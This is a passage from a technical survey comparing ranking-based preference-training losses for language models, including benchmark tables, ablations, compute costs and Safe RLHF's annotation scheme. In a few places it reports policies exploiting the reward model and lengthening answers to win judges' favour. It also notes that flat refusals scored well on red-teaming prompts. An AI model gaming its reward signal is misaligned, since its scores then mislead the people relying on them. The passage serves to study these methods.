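$$L = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{\exp\big(p_k / T_k^k\big)}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} \exp\big(p_i / T_k^i\big)}, \qquad T_k^i = \frac{1}{r_k - r_i}\;\;(i>k), \qquad T_k^k = \min_{i>k} T_k^i$$

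The temperatures T make the loss depend on the size of the rewards as well as their order. The gradient on each lower response contains the factor 1/T, so when a lower response is nearly as good as the current best, its temperature is high and the loss barely pushes it down. In the first choice, rewards of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 give the two lower responses temperatures of 2 and 1.4. Rewards of 0.8, 0.79 and −5, which RRHF's ranking loss treats the same as the first set, give 100 and 0.17, so the near-tie has almost no effect and the very bad response has a large one.

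Song and colleagues removed parts of the loss in turn and trained LLaMA-7B on the HH data, using either the original response pairs or those pairs plus a third response from Alpaca or ChatGPT. They scored the results from 0 to 100 with a different reward model from the one that had ranked the training responses.

| Version of PRO | Original pairs | Third response from Alpaca | Third response from ChatGPT |
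|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |
| Only the first choice in each list | not applicable | 58.11 | 67.75 |
| Without temperatures | 55.04 | 58.40 | 68.40 |
| Without imitation | 53.25 | 59.71 | 67.84 |
| Without either | 46.17 | 32.33 | 43.16 |

With neither safeguard, training collapses. Song and colleagues suggest that the plain ranking loss penalizes responses that are almost as good as the best one. Either safeguard prevents most of the damage, and with imitation in place, the temperatures change the score by less than half a point. Ranking second place against third adds only 0.2 to 0.6 points, so nearly all of PRO's benefit in this test comes from separating the best response from the others.

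In a further test with up to five responses per prompt, longer lists generally gave higher scores. Extra responses from Alpaca soon stopped helping, while those from ChatGPT kept helping. With four responses per prompt, adding responses from a mix of weaker and stronger models beat adding two from Alpaca. This test cannot isolate the value of a longer ranking, because adding ChatGPT's responses also improves the best response in the list, which the policy imitates. The researchers also raised the weight on imitation from 0.05 for two responses to 0.8 for five.

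### LiPO-λ: weighting pairs by what a swap would change

Search engines have long faced a similar problem, as they must learn to put the most relevant documents first. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, applied the loss functions from that field to language models. Each response has a quality label ψ between 0 and 1 and a score s = β log(π/π_ref), as in DPO. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, is DPO's logistic loss summed over all pairs, with a weight Δ on each:

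$$L = \sum_{\psi_i > \psi_j} \Delta_{ij} \log\big(1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}\big), \qquad \Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here τ is a response's position in the list sorted by the policy's current scores. The weight is how much discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a standard measure of search quality, would change if the two responses swapped positions. DCG gives the most credit for good items near the top, so a pair gets the most weight when its labels differ widely and one of the two responses is at or near first place.

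Liu and colleagues give an example of two lists with three responses each. The responses differ widely in quality in the first list, with labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, but are about equally good in the second, with labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. RRHF's ranking term, the pairwise logistic loss and the Plackett–Luce loss use only the order of the labels, which is the same in both lists. At the start of DPO training, for example, every score is zero, so the pairwise logistic loss is 2.08 for either list and the Plackett–Luce loss is 1.79.

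LiPO-λ's weights differ by a factor of about fifty. If the policy currently has the three responses in the right order, and the logarithms are base 2, the weights are:

| Pair | Labels 0.99, 0.50, 0.01 | Labels 0.51, 0.50, 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.211 | 0.0036 |
| First and third | 0.490 | 0.0098 |
| Second and third | 0.053 | 0.0013 |

The second list therefore has almost no influence on training, which makes sense if its order is little better than random. The weights also change as the policy changes. If the policy ranked the middling response in the first list highest, the weight on the pair of middling and bad responses would rise from 0.053 to 0.204.

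The losses so far compare as follows:

| Method | Score of a response | How the loss uses the responses | Do reward gaps matter? | Imitation term? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | Average log probability | Hinge on every pair | No | Yes |
| SLiC-HF | Total log probability | Hinge with a margin on selected pairs | No | Yes |
| SimPO | Average log probability | Logistic loss with a margin on one pair | No | No |
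| List form of DPO | Log-ratio to the reference model | Plackett–Luce | No | No |
| PRO | Average log probability | Plackett–Luce with temperatures | Yes | Yes |
| LiPO-λ | Log-ratio to the reference model | Weighted logistic loss on every pair | Yes | No |

### Better data or a better loss?

Liu and colleagues compared these types of loss while holding everything else fixed. They sampled eight responses per prompt from a 770-million-parameter T5 model and used an 11-billion-parameter ranking model to judge every pair. Each response's label was its average chance of winning. Every loss used the same lists, labels and log-ratio scores. The hinge and Plackett–Luce rows below therefore test the shape of the SLiC-HF and PRO losses, without their original scores, imitation terms or temperatures.

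The tasks were summarising Reddit posts and answering the helpfulness prompts in the HH data. The table shows how often each of two judges preferred the trained model's output to the reference text. One judge was the proxy reward model, which is the paper's name for the ranking model that had supplied the labels, and the other was Google's PaLM 2.

| Loss | Summaries, proxy | Summaries, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, proxy | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
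|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error on each label | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Softmax over the list | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
| Pairwise logistic (DPO on all pairs) | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

Plackett–Luce, which models the whole ranking, did no better here than treating the same list as a set of unrelated pairs. The softmax loss, which also uses the whole list, did much worse. LiPO-λ did best in every column, but its 1.1-point lead on summaries, as judged by PaLM 2, is within the margin of error. The proxy figures are less reliable because the same model supplied the labels and was used to choose which checkpoint of each run to keep.

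Human raters saw outputs from three of the policies side by side and picked the best. On summaries, they chose LiPO-λ 40 percent of the time, pairwise logistic 19 percent and Plackett–Luce 16 percent, with no preference in the remaining cases. On dialogue, they chose LiPO-λ 27 percent of the time and the other two 20 percent each. When the team repeated the summarisation test with an 11-billion-parameter policy, raters chose LiPO-λ 27 percent of the time, pairwise logistic 25 percent and Plackett–Luce 19 percent, so LiPO-λ's lead over pairwise logistic fell from 21 percentage points to 2. Better weighting may therefore matter less for stronger models, although one comparison on one task is weak evidence.

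Varying the number of responses per prompt separates the benefit of training on lists from the benefit of using a list loss. On the summarisation task, most of the losses gave better results when the lists grew beyond two responses, including the pairwise logistic loss that DPO uses. DPO can therefore get much of the benefit of lists by training on more pairs per prompt. LiPO-λ was the only loss whose results kept improving steadily as the lists grew longer. One plausible reason is that long lists contain many pairs of responses that are nearly equal in quality, and equal weighting counts these as heavily as pairs with a clear winner.

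Both parts of the weight, the label gap and the position factor, contribute, since fixing either at a constant gave worse results. In another test, the team trained on about 2,600 lists of three responses that people had ranked but not scored. Every such list gets the same three labels, so LiPO-λ can benefit only from its weighting by position. LiPO-λ won 27.1 percent of comparisons with the reference text, against 25.5 percent for pairwise logistic and 23.5 percent for Plackett–Luce. With 155 test prompts, its lead over pairwise logistic is two or three prompts.

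Longer lists also take more work to label, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the list's length. A list of eight has 28 pairs, compared with seven matches in SLiC-HF's tournament. Liu and colleagues studied only offline training. Their dialogue data covered only helpfulness, so the experiment does not show how list losses affect harmlessness.

### Rank-choice models: how much of the ranking is useful?

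*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) treats preference training as a problem from marketing research, where analysts estimate what shoppers value by looking at which products they pick. Its framework, ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), can use any statistical model of how people choose the best item, or the top few, from a set. DPO and the list form based on Plackett–Luce are special cases.

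The model that worked best for them, Mallows-RMJ, ignores how far apart the responses are. Each step down the true ranking multiplies a response's chance of being the person's choice by a constant φ between 0 and 1. If φ is 0.5, the best of three responses wins 57 percent of the time, the second 29 percent and the third 14 percent, however large the differences in quality. After smoothing, the loss for choosing y_w from a set S is

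$$L = -\log \phi(x) \sum_{i \in S,\, i \neq w} \sigma(s_i - s_w)$$

where s is DPO's score. The sum is a soft count of the responses that the policy ranks above the chosen one. The factor −log φ(x), which the researchers estimate for each prompt, gives more weight to prompts on which preferences are clear. This loss also responds to errors differently from DPO's. DPO pushes hardest on the pairs that the policy gets most badly wrong, whereas this gradient is largest for close pairs and fades for bad mistakes. That limits the harm from a wrong label, at the cost of slower correction when the label is right.

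Tang and Feng trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 Instruct model on lists of up to five responses ranked by a reward model. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers a policy's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

| Loss and feedback | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 40.2% | 41.2% |
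| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two of five | 38.5% | 33.0% |
| Plackett–Luce, top two of five | 47.7% | 40.1% |
| Mallows-RMJ, one pair | 48.7% | 39.3% |
| Mallows-RMJ, best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% |
| Mallows-RMJ, top two of five | 53.0% | 42.0% |

The best version beats DPO by 12.8 points on the plain win rate, but 8.5 of those points come from changing the loss on single pairs. Learning which of five responses was best adds 2.5 points, and learning which was second best adds 1.8. With length control, the total lead over DPO shrinks to 0.7 points, so longer answers explain much of the apparent gain. The length-controlled result also varies by model. The same method beat DPO by 6.3 points on Mistral-7B and lost to it by 2.4 on Gemma-2-9B.

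Ranking more of the list did not help. With five responses, the plain win rate was 53.0 percent when training used the top two, 52.6 percent with the top three and 51.1 percent with the full order. Tang and Feng suggest that the lower ranks are harder to judge and so add noise. In PRO's ablation, ranking second place above third also added little.

Tang and Feng's results conflict with LiPO's on two points. Training DPO on more pairs per prompt hurt in their experiments but helped in LiPO's. A loss that ignores the size of quality differences also did well in their experiments, whereas LiPO-λ gained from using that information. The two teams used different models and data, and Tang and Feng's main comparison does not include LiPO-λ. Both sets of results are still evidence against weighting every pair in a list equally.

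### Objectives from 2026

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) proposes f-RPO, which turns a ranked list into two distributions, one mostly of high-ranked responses and the other mostly of low-ranked ones. Training estimates the distance between them with an f-divergence, one of a family of distance measures that includes KL divergence. The policy then becomes the reference model reweighted towards responses that are more common in the first distribution.

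The version based on total variation, another member of that family, is simple enough to write out. With the paper's weights and three responses ordered from best to worst, the loss is

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-0.67\,\sigma(s_1) - 0.11\,\sigma(s_2) + 0.78\,\sigma(s_3)\big]$$

Training raises the best response's score strongly and the middle one's slightly, and lowers the worst one's. Each response has its own term in the loss, unlike in Plackett–Luce, where only differences between scores matter. A policy therefore cannot satisfy this loss just by lowering all its scores, with the bad ones falling faster. Ranking losses have this weakness, which RRHF's imitation term has to counter.

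The researchers also proved that, at the optimum, DPO's score puts responses in the true order. The policy's probabilities follow the same order if β is small enough for the training signal to outweigh any opposite ordering in the reference model's probabilities. For example, if the reference model assigns a worse response 20 times the probability of a better one, and the training signal separates them by 0.3, β must be at most 0.3/log 20, or about 0.1. The proof assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

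Haldar and colleagues trained base models without prior instruction tuning and measured how often a judge preferred the trained model's responses to the original's. On Qwen 1.5B, the total-variation version won 81 percent of comparisons, against 59 percent for Mallows-RMJ and 57 percent for the list form of DPO. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the three methods won 55, 51 and 49 percent, respectively. The list form of DPO therefore brought no improvement over the original Llama model, so the results at that size may reflect weak training of every method more than differences between losses.

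They also found that the list form of DPO beat the pairwise form, unlike in the LiPO experiment. They measured the rank correlation between a 0.5-billion-parameter model's probabilities and the true order, where 1 is perfect agreement. It rose from 0.031 before training to 0.113 with lists and 0.100 with pairs. But both methods had the same number of training steps, and splitting a list of five yields ten separate examples, so the pairwise version probably covered fewer prompts. LiPO's pairwise loss used every pair in a list at once. The two experiments also used different measures, and a model that orders existing responses well does not necessarily write good ones.

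*Beyond Pairs* (2026) replaces the ranked list with a graph of preferences, so responses do not need a single order. It reports better results than pairwise and list-based DPO on mathematics and programming problems. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (2026) applies the list-based approach to reinforcement learning. The policy samples a group of responses, each receives a numerical reward, and training moves the policy's relative probabilities within the group towards a target distribution computed from those rewards. When the group has only two responses, the loss is close to DPO's.

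### When annotators disagree

All the methods above fit one ranking to each list, even if different people would order the responses differently. A longer ranking reveals more about the person who made it, so lists help with these differences in a way that pairs cannot.

*MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four responses. Suppose half of the annotators rank them A, B, C, D and the other half B, A, D, C. A population split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D would produce the same statistics for any two or three of the responses, so only rankings of all four can distinguish the two populations. In general, rankings of m responses cannot identify a mixture of k Plackett–Luce models when m is at most 2k − 1. Pairwise comparisons therefore cannot identify even two groups without further assumptions.

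MoPLEx fits one Plackett–Luce model per group, each as a small add-on to the same language model. It alternates between estimating which group produced each ranking and retraining the models on those estimates. To lengthen short rankings, it generates extra responses with the untrained model and adds them, unordered, at the bottom. This placement is an approximation, but in a check on one dataset, over 81 percent of the generated responses scored below the existing ones.

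Li and colleagues tested MoPLEx on a dataset that ranks four responses by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness. They treated each criterion as a group and kept only prompts on which the criteria disagreed. MoPLEx assigned 70.9 percent of rankings to the right criterion, while mixtures of Bradley–Terry models assigned at most 27.2 percent correctly, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. MoPLEx also predicted 75.0 percent of pairwise preferences correctly, compared with 63.3 percent for LiPO and 58.2 percent for DPO.

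Most of that improvement came from modelling the groups separately. Accuracy fell to 65.5 percent when the researchers replaced the mixture with a single Plackett–Luce model, but only to 71.6 percent when they kept the mixture and split the rankings into pairs. The tests measured how well a 0.6-billion-parameter model ranked existing responses, so they do not show whether its own responses would satisfy each group better.

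*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) handles conflicting criteria by mixing the preferences from each into one target distribution over the responses, so several responses can receive substantial probability when each suits a different trade-off. Across three models, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 2.5 to 4.8 points higher than with DPO. The method needs labels that already separate the criteria, whereas MoPLEx is designed to recover the criteria from the rankings alone.

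## Do ranking methods match PPO and DPO in comparative tests?

RRHF matched PPO in the experiments in its original paper, but other research groups have usually found that it performs worse than DPO and much worse than carefully tuned PPO. The size of the gap depends heavily on the quality of the training responses. In newer tests, training on fresh responses from the policy matters more than the choice of loss.

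### A test on the Helpful and Harmless data

Xu and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the HH data with several methods. One was iterative DPO, which samples new responses from the policy, labels them with a reward model, trains on the resulting pairs and repeats. They scored the results with a public OpenAssistant reward model that was not used in training. They also had GPT-4 compare the trained models' responses to 100 prompts with the SFT model's responses and with the dataset's preferred responses. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

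| Method | Average reward | Wins, ties and losses against SFT | Wins, ties and losses against preferred responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29, 37, 34 | 28, 33, 39 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 34, 33, 33 | 37, 26, 37 |
| SFT | 0.532 | – | – |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53, 31, 16 | 55, 21, 24 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54, 33, 13 | 55, 18, 27 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58, 29, 13 | 57, 21, 22 |

RRHF and PRO did no better than plain SFT, while DPO and PPO clearly beat it. PPO's lead over DPO is less certain. When GPT-4 compared the two, PPO had 42 wins, 28 ties and 30 losses, and chance alone would give it at least that many wins about 10 percent of the time. Human raters also favoured PPO, by 45 percent to 29. The prompt asked GPT-4 only which response was more helpful, so the GPT-4 results do not measure harmlessness.

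Xu and colleagues tried several batch sizes for DPO and studied PPO's settings in detail, but they don't report the settings or describe the training responses for RRHF or PRO. If RRHF was trained on only the two responses per prompt in HH, its poor result is unsurprising, because in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, training on those two responses alone lowered Alpaca's average reward from −1.18 to −1.31.

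Three changes to PPO improved its results. Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a common spread. Larger batches, of 512 responses instead of 64, make each update less noisy. Slowly updating the reference model towards the policy stops the KL penalty from tying the policy to its starting point. The table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time. The programming column shows how many introductory problems from the APPS benchmark a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

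| Version | HH reward | Programming problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| PPO with small batches | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| Plus advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| Plus large batches | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| Plus moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On programming tasks, these settings determined whether PPO improved performance or seriously hurt it. On HH they hardly mattered, and even the basic version of PPO beat DPO. Doubling the KL penalty weight β from 0.1 to 0.2 had a larger effect there, cutting PPO's reward from 0.718 to 0.629.

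Xu and colleagues attribute DPO's deficit to its fixed data. In their three-response counterexample, a policy that gives 90 percent of its probability to an unrated response minimises the DPO loss. RRHF's ranking term is also zero for this policy, because the preferred response is more probable than the rejected one. However, RRHF's imitation term is −log 0.1, or 2.3, because the preferred response has only 10 percent of the probability. That term reaches zero only when the preferred response has all the probability. It therefore gives RRHF some protection against drifting towards unrated responses, but it also keeps the policy close to the best responses in RRHF's collection.

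Narrow data also lowers PPO's performance, since its reward model is trained on the same comparisons. When Xu and colleagues trained on only one of HH's helpfulness subsets, PPO's reward fell to 0.602 and DPO's to 0.544, barely above SFT.

### PRO's own comparison

Song and colleagues reported results more favorable to ranking methods. They used LLaMA-7B, the HH data and the same separate grading model as in their ablation of PRO. The first three columns below use only the original response pairs. "Helpful" is one of three helpfulness subsets, and "all" covers those three and the harmless subset. In the last two columns, each prompt has a third response from Alpaca or ChatGPT.

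| Method | Harmless | Helpful | All | All, with Alpaca | All, with ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the best response | 55.96 | 41.36 | 48.83 | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RLHF | 55.05 | 42.16 | 48.93 | 57.28 | 58.65 |
| DPO | 54.43 | 50.13 | 52.75 | 59.27 | 64.10 |
| RRHF | 53.98 | 48.23 | 52.25 | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| PRO | 62.96 | 48.51 | 55.35 | 58.72 | 67.97 |

On the original pairs, RRHF came within half a point of DPO, and both beat RLHF. But the gains for RRHF and DPO came from the helpful prompts, and both scored below plain imitation on the harmless subset. PRO's advantage was on the harmless subset, where it led RRHF by 9.0 points, compared with only 0.3 on the helpful one.

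Song and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easier to learn because it depends largely on tone and politeness, while helpfulness requires knowledge. That does not explain why RRHF and DPO failed to gain on the harmless prompts. PRO's high score there may partly reflect wording that the evaluation model happens to score highly. When the researchers removed PRO's imitation term, its harmless score rose further, to 67.20, while its word overlap with the dataset's responses fell by more than 40 percent.

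Better responses raised scores more than changing the method did. Adding a ChatGPT response for each prompt raised every score in the "all" column by about 10 to 15 points, whereas the best and worst methods on the original pairs were only 6.5 points apart. With these responses added, PRO came close to ChatGPT's own score of 68.48. RRHF scored lower than simple imitation of the highest-reward response on both enlarged datasets. This conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' finding that the ranking term accounted for most of RRHF's gain, but fits the later arithmetic experiment, in which ranking added little to imitation.

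PRO did worse with human raters than with the reward model. Against the dataset's preferred responses, PRO trained on the original pairs won 22.5 percent of human comparisons, lost 21.25 percent and tied the rest. With GPT-4 as the judge, it won 55 percent and lost 41 percent on the same prompts. In Xu and colleagues' test, GPT-4 rated PRO equal to the preferred responses, which agrees with Song's human raters.

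### Tests on newer models

Meng and colleagues compared RRHF with DPO and SimPO on Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B. In the "base" setups, they applied SFT to each base model, then trained it on existing responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. In the "instruct" setups, they started from a public instruction-tuned model and trained it on the best and worst of five responses it had generated. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 Turbo.

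| Method | Mistral, base | Mistral, instruct | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.4% | 17.1% | 6.2% | 26.0% |
| RRHF | 11.6% | 25.3% | 12.1% | 31.3% |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9% | 24.1% | 12.3% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |

Unlike in Xu and colleagues' test, RRHF improved on its starting point in all four setups, but it still trailed DPO in each. On Mistral, the gap was 3.5 points in the base setup and 1.5 in the instruct setup. On Llama 3, it was 6.1 and 9.0. RRHF did beat DPO once on Arena-Hard, a set of harder technical questions, by 18.1 percent to 16.3 percent on the instruction-tuned Mistral.

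Of the groups that tested RRHF as a baseline, Meng and colleagues were the most open about how they tuned it. They searched four learning rates for every method and four weights for RRHF's imitation term. They tried three values of β for DPO and twelve combinations of β and γ for SimPO, which somewhat favoured SimPO. Their setups also gave RRHF only one pair of responses per prompt, so it could not benefit from ranking a longer list.

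Training the base Mistral model with RRHF cut its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 28.1 percent to 4.8 percent. DPO cut it to 21.8 percent and SimPO to 22.2 percent. On the instruction-tuned Mistral, RRHF lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. Meng and colleagues suggest that an imitation loss helps another method, ORPO, preserve mathematical ability, but RRHF also has an imitation loss, so that alone is not enough to preserve it.

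### Why the papers disagree

In each paper, the favoured method performed best. Yuan and colleagues reported a narrow win for RRHF, Song and colleagues a win for PRO, and Meng and colleagues a win for SimPO. Xu and colleagues, who set out to improve PPO, found PPO best. Researchers know their own method's settings better than a baseline's, so unequal tuning probably explains some of this pattern.

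The studies differed most in their PPO baselines. Song and colleagues' RLHF gained only 0.1 points over imitation on the original pairs, whereas Xu and colleagues' PPO made large gains on the same dataset, even before they improved its settings. The two groups used different base models and evaluation models, but such a small gain suggests a weak RLHF run. Yuan and colleagues did not fully tune PPO either, so the tie they found between RRHF and PPO may reflect a weak baseline more than the merits of the two methods.

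Xu and Song also scored the policies differently from Yuan and colleagues. Both graded them with a reward model that was not used in training, and RRHF looked worse in both tests.

DPO's lead on HH may depend on the implementation too. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, could not reproduce DPO baselines on HH with the official code. A second implementation was unstable, with large differences between runs, and DPO did not beat SFT. They dropped the dataset from their study.

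In the LiPO experiment, a hinge loss and DPO's logistic loss gave similar results on the same lists, so changing only the loss seems to make less difference. RRHF's deficit against DPO therefore probably comes more from its data, its lack of a reference model and its imitation term than from its hinge loss.

### What each method costs

RRHF's clearest advantage is that only the policy has to be in memory during training.

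| Method | Networks in memory during training | Source of training responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network, reward model, reference model | Generated throughout training |
| GRPO | Policy, reward model, reference model | A group per prompt, generated throughout training |
| DPO | Policy, reference model | An existing dataset, or sampled once |
| RRHF | Policy | An existing dataset, usually with newly sampled responses |
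| SimPO | Policy | An existing dataset, or sampled once |

These counts can fall further. GRPO needs no reward model if a program can check the answers, and no reference model if there is no KL penalty. DPO can compute the reference model's probabilities before training and then unload it. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO cut running time by about 20 percent and memory use by about 10 percent compared with ordinary DPO, so dropping the reference model saves less than one would expect from the number of networks.

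RRHF moves some of the work out of the training loop but does not eliminate it. With k responses per prompt, it requires generating any that are missing, scoring all k with a reward model, and passing all k through the policy at every training step. With six responses, the policy processes three times as many sequences per prompt as in DPO. However, the scores can be reused, and the responses can be generated beforehand on separate hardware.

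Yuan and colleagues report that RRHF training on eight A100 GPUs took four to six hours with responses sampled beforehand and about 30 hours with online sampling, 5 to 7.5 times as long. The four-to-six-hour figure excludes the time needed to sample the responses.

PPO can run without a large cluster. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a PPO run took 12 to 18 hours on two GPUs, and training the reward model took another one to six hours. The PPO run therefore used 24 to 36 GPU-hours, compared with 32 to 48 for RRHF's offline training, but the data and hardware differed, so the figures are not directly comparable. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, reports that PPO takes four to eight times the training resources of the direct methods.

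### GRPO and the return to online training

GRPO combines online reinforcement learning with RRHF's idea of comparing several responses to the same prompt. The policy generates k responses, a reward model or an automatic checker scores them, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} r_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(r_i - r_j)$$

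The second form shows the link to ranking, since the advantage is the average gap between a response's reward and the rewards in its group. Training then raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others, using the same kind of clipping as PPO.

If three responses have rewards of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, their average is 0.4 and GRPO gives them advantages of 0.4, −0.1 and −0.3. Rewards of 0.8, 0.79 and −5 give advantages of 1.94, 1.93 and −3.86, so GRPO makes both good responses more probable and strongly reduces the probability of the bad one. RRHF's ranking loss uses only the order of the rewards, so it treats the two sets alike and falls to zero once the policy ranks the responses correctly. GRPO keeps updating the policy as long as the rewards in a group differ. The original version of GRPO also divides the advantages by the standard deviation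 of the group's rewards, which makes the updates more equal in size across prompts.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) classifies GRPO as a method that can't be reduced to the kind of pairwise loss that DPO and SimPO use, because each GRPO update depends on the whole group of responses. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), most open-source alignment frameworks used GRPO as their default reinforcement learning algorithm by mid-2026.

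*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with several versions of DPO to separate the effect of the loss from that of fresh data. All runs started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct. Offline DPO used only responses from this starting model. Semi-online DPO updated the response-generating model every few training steps, and online DPO updated it at every step. One set of runs used mathematics problems with checkable answers, and the other used ordinary user requests scored by a reward model.

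| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Training DPO on fresh responses, with the same loss, raised its win rate by 30 points. Online DPO and GRPO were close on mathematics, and neither was consistently better on user requests. GRPO trailed on AlpacaEval 2 but led on Arena-Hard, 54.3 to 50.4, with GPT-4o as the judge. The policies learned to write longer answers because the reward model scored them higher, so even the length-controlled win rates may overstate the improvement.

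Lanchantin and colleagues found that training DPO on every pairing of a correct and an incorrect solution in a group gave no substantial gain over using one random pair. Adding an imitation loss did not help either. Both changes resemble parts of RRHF, which suggests that they matter less once the training responses are fresh. On mathematics, DPO did as well with updates every 100 steps as at every step. This semi-online result is more encouraging for RRHF, whose repeated rounds of sampling and training are a slower version of the same approach.

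Fully online training is riskier for losses without a reference model. Çağatan and Akgün showed that SimPO, apart from its length normalisation and margin, corresponds to maximising reward plus entropy, the same objective that Mao and colleagues had linked to RRHF's ranking term. They then optimised this objective online, training models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts. With 2.8 billion parameters, every version exploited the reward model and failed to beat SFT, even at learning rates at least ten times lower than the one that worked with a KL penalty. The smaller and larger models were stable at a low learning rate, but the smaller one did about as well without the entropy term. RRHF also failed with online sampling, and Yuan and colleagues had to add a KL penalty to fix it.

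In a broader comparison, *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) also found little gain from changing the loss. Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each. No alternative was significantly better than DPO, and a hinge-loss version scored 49.9 percent against DPO's 49.8. However, the test could easily miss moderate differences. ORPO's 4.1-point lead was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

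In a separate comparison at the same model size, a version of GRPO scored 58.0 percent on GSM8K, SFT 54.4 and DPO 49.1. Li attributes much of the difference to how reliably the models formatted their answers. On harder mathematics problems, GRPO and DPO scored almost the same, at 26.6 and 26.5 percent. GRPO took about six times as long to run as SFT.

SimPO was the worst of the 20 losses at 1.5 billion parameters but the best of five offline methods at 7 billion, with 85.8 percent against DPO's 83.9. The poor result on the small model may come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which sets the preferred response's target lead over the rejected one at 5 in average log probability per token. The settings that Meng and colleagues chose put that target between 0.12 and 0.8.

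Offline methods are still useful when computing power is limited. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* recommends SimPO as the default for most users and PPO when the preference data cover too few kinds of response. It also cites an 8 percent improvement from better preference data, compared with 2.5 percent from replacing DPO with PPO. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), which proposes a new offline loss, argues that some known causes of DPO's deficit do not apply to every offline method, so a better loss might still close the gap in some settings. Neither Lanchantin and colleagues nor Li tested RRHF, PRO or LiPO-λ, so it is still unknown how these losses would compare with GRPO on equally fresh responses.

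## How does Safe RLHF collect and model helpfulness and harmlessness separately?

Safe RLHF uses two rankings of each set of responses, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, plus a yes-or-no safety label for each response. The helpfulness ranking trains the reward model, and the harmlessness ranking and safety labels train the cost model. RRHF, DPO and similar methods usually use a single quality ranking for each set.

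### Two stages of annotation

Dai and colleagues took their annotation scheme from *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a related project at Peking University. Crowdworkers on that project first judged safety and ranked responses in a single pass. The researchers rejected every batch of labels from the first two weeks, and much of the ranking data was unusable. People disagreed about what counts as a harmless answer to a harmful question, for example whether an incorrect answer is also harmful, or how an assistant should discuss gun control.

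Ji and colleagues then split the work into two stages:

1. **Safety label.** Annotators read a question and its answer together and check them against 14 categories of harm, including violence, financial crime, privacy violation and self-harm. The pair is safe only if it poses no risk in any category.
2. **Ranking.** Annotators see several responses to one prompt, along with the labels from the first stage. They rank the responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe response must come above every unsafe one.

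Agreement between annotators and researchers in quality checks rose by about 15 percent after the change.

In the first stage, annotators judge the question and answer together because a harmful question can have a safe answer. For example, if someone asks how to steal from a shop, a reply that theft is illegal makes the exchange safe. Replying "I agree!" to a bigoted claim makes the exchange unsafe, even though the reply itself contains no offensive words.

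Safe RLHF instructed annotators to ignore law and morality when ranking helpfulness and to consider only whether an answer does what the user asked. A detailed plan for a crime therefore ranks above a vague one. In the harmlessness ranking, a flat refusal counts as safe, but a response that adds advice, facts or legal guidance ranks higher. This partly addresses a problem Bai and colleagues had found at Anthropic, where flat refusals scored very well on red-teaming prompts.

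For Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues collected three to six responses per prompt, which gives between 3 and 15 pairs.

### How the two orders can disagree

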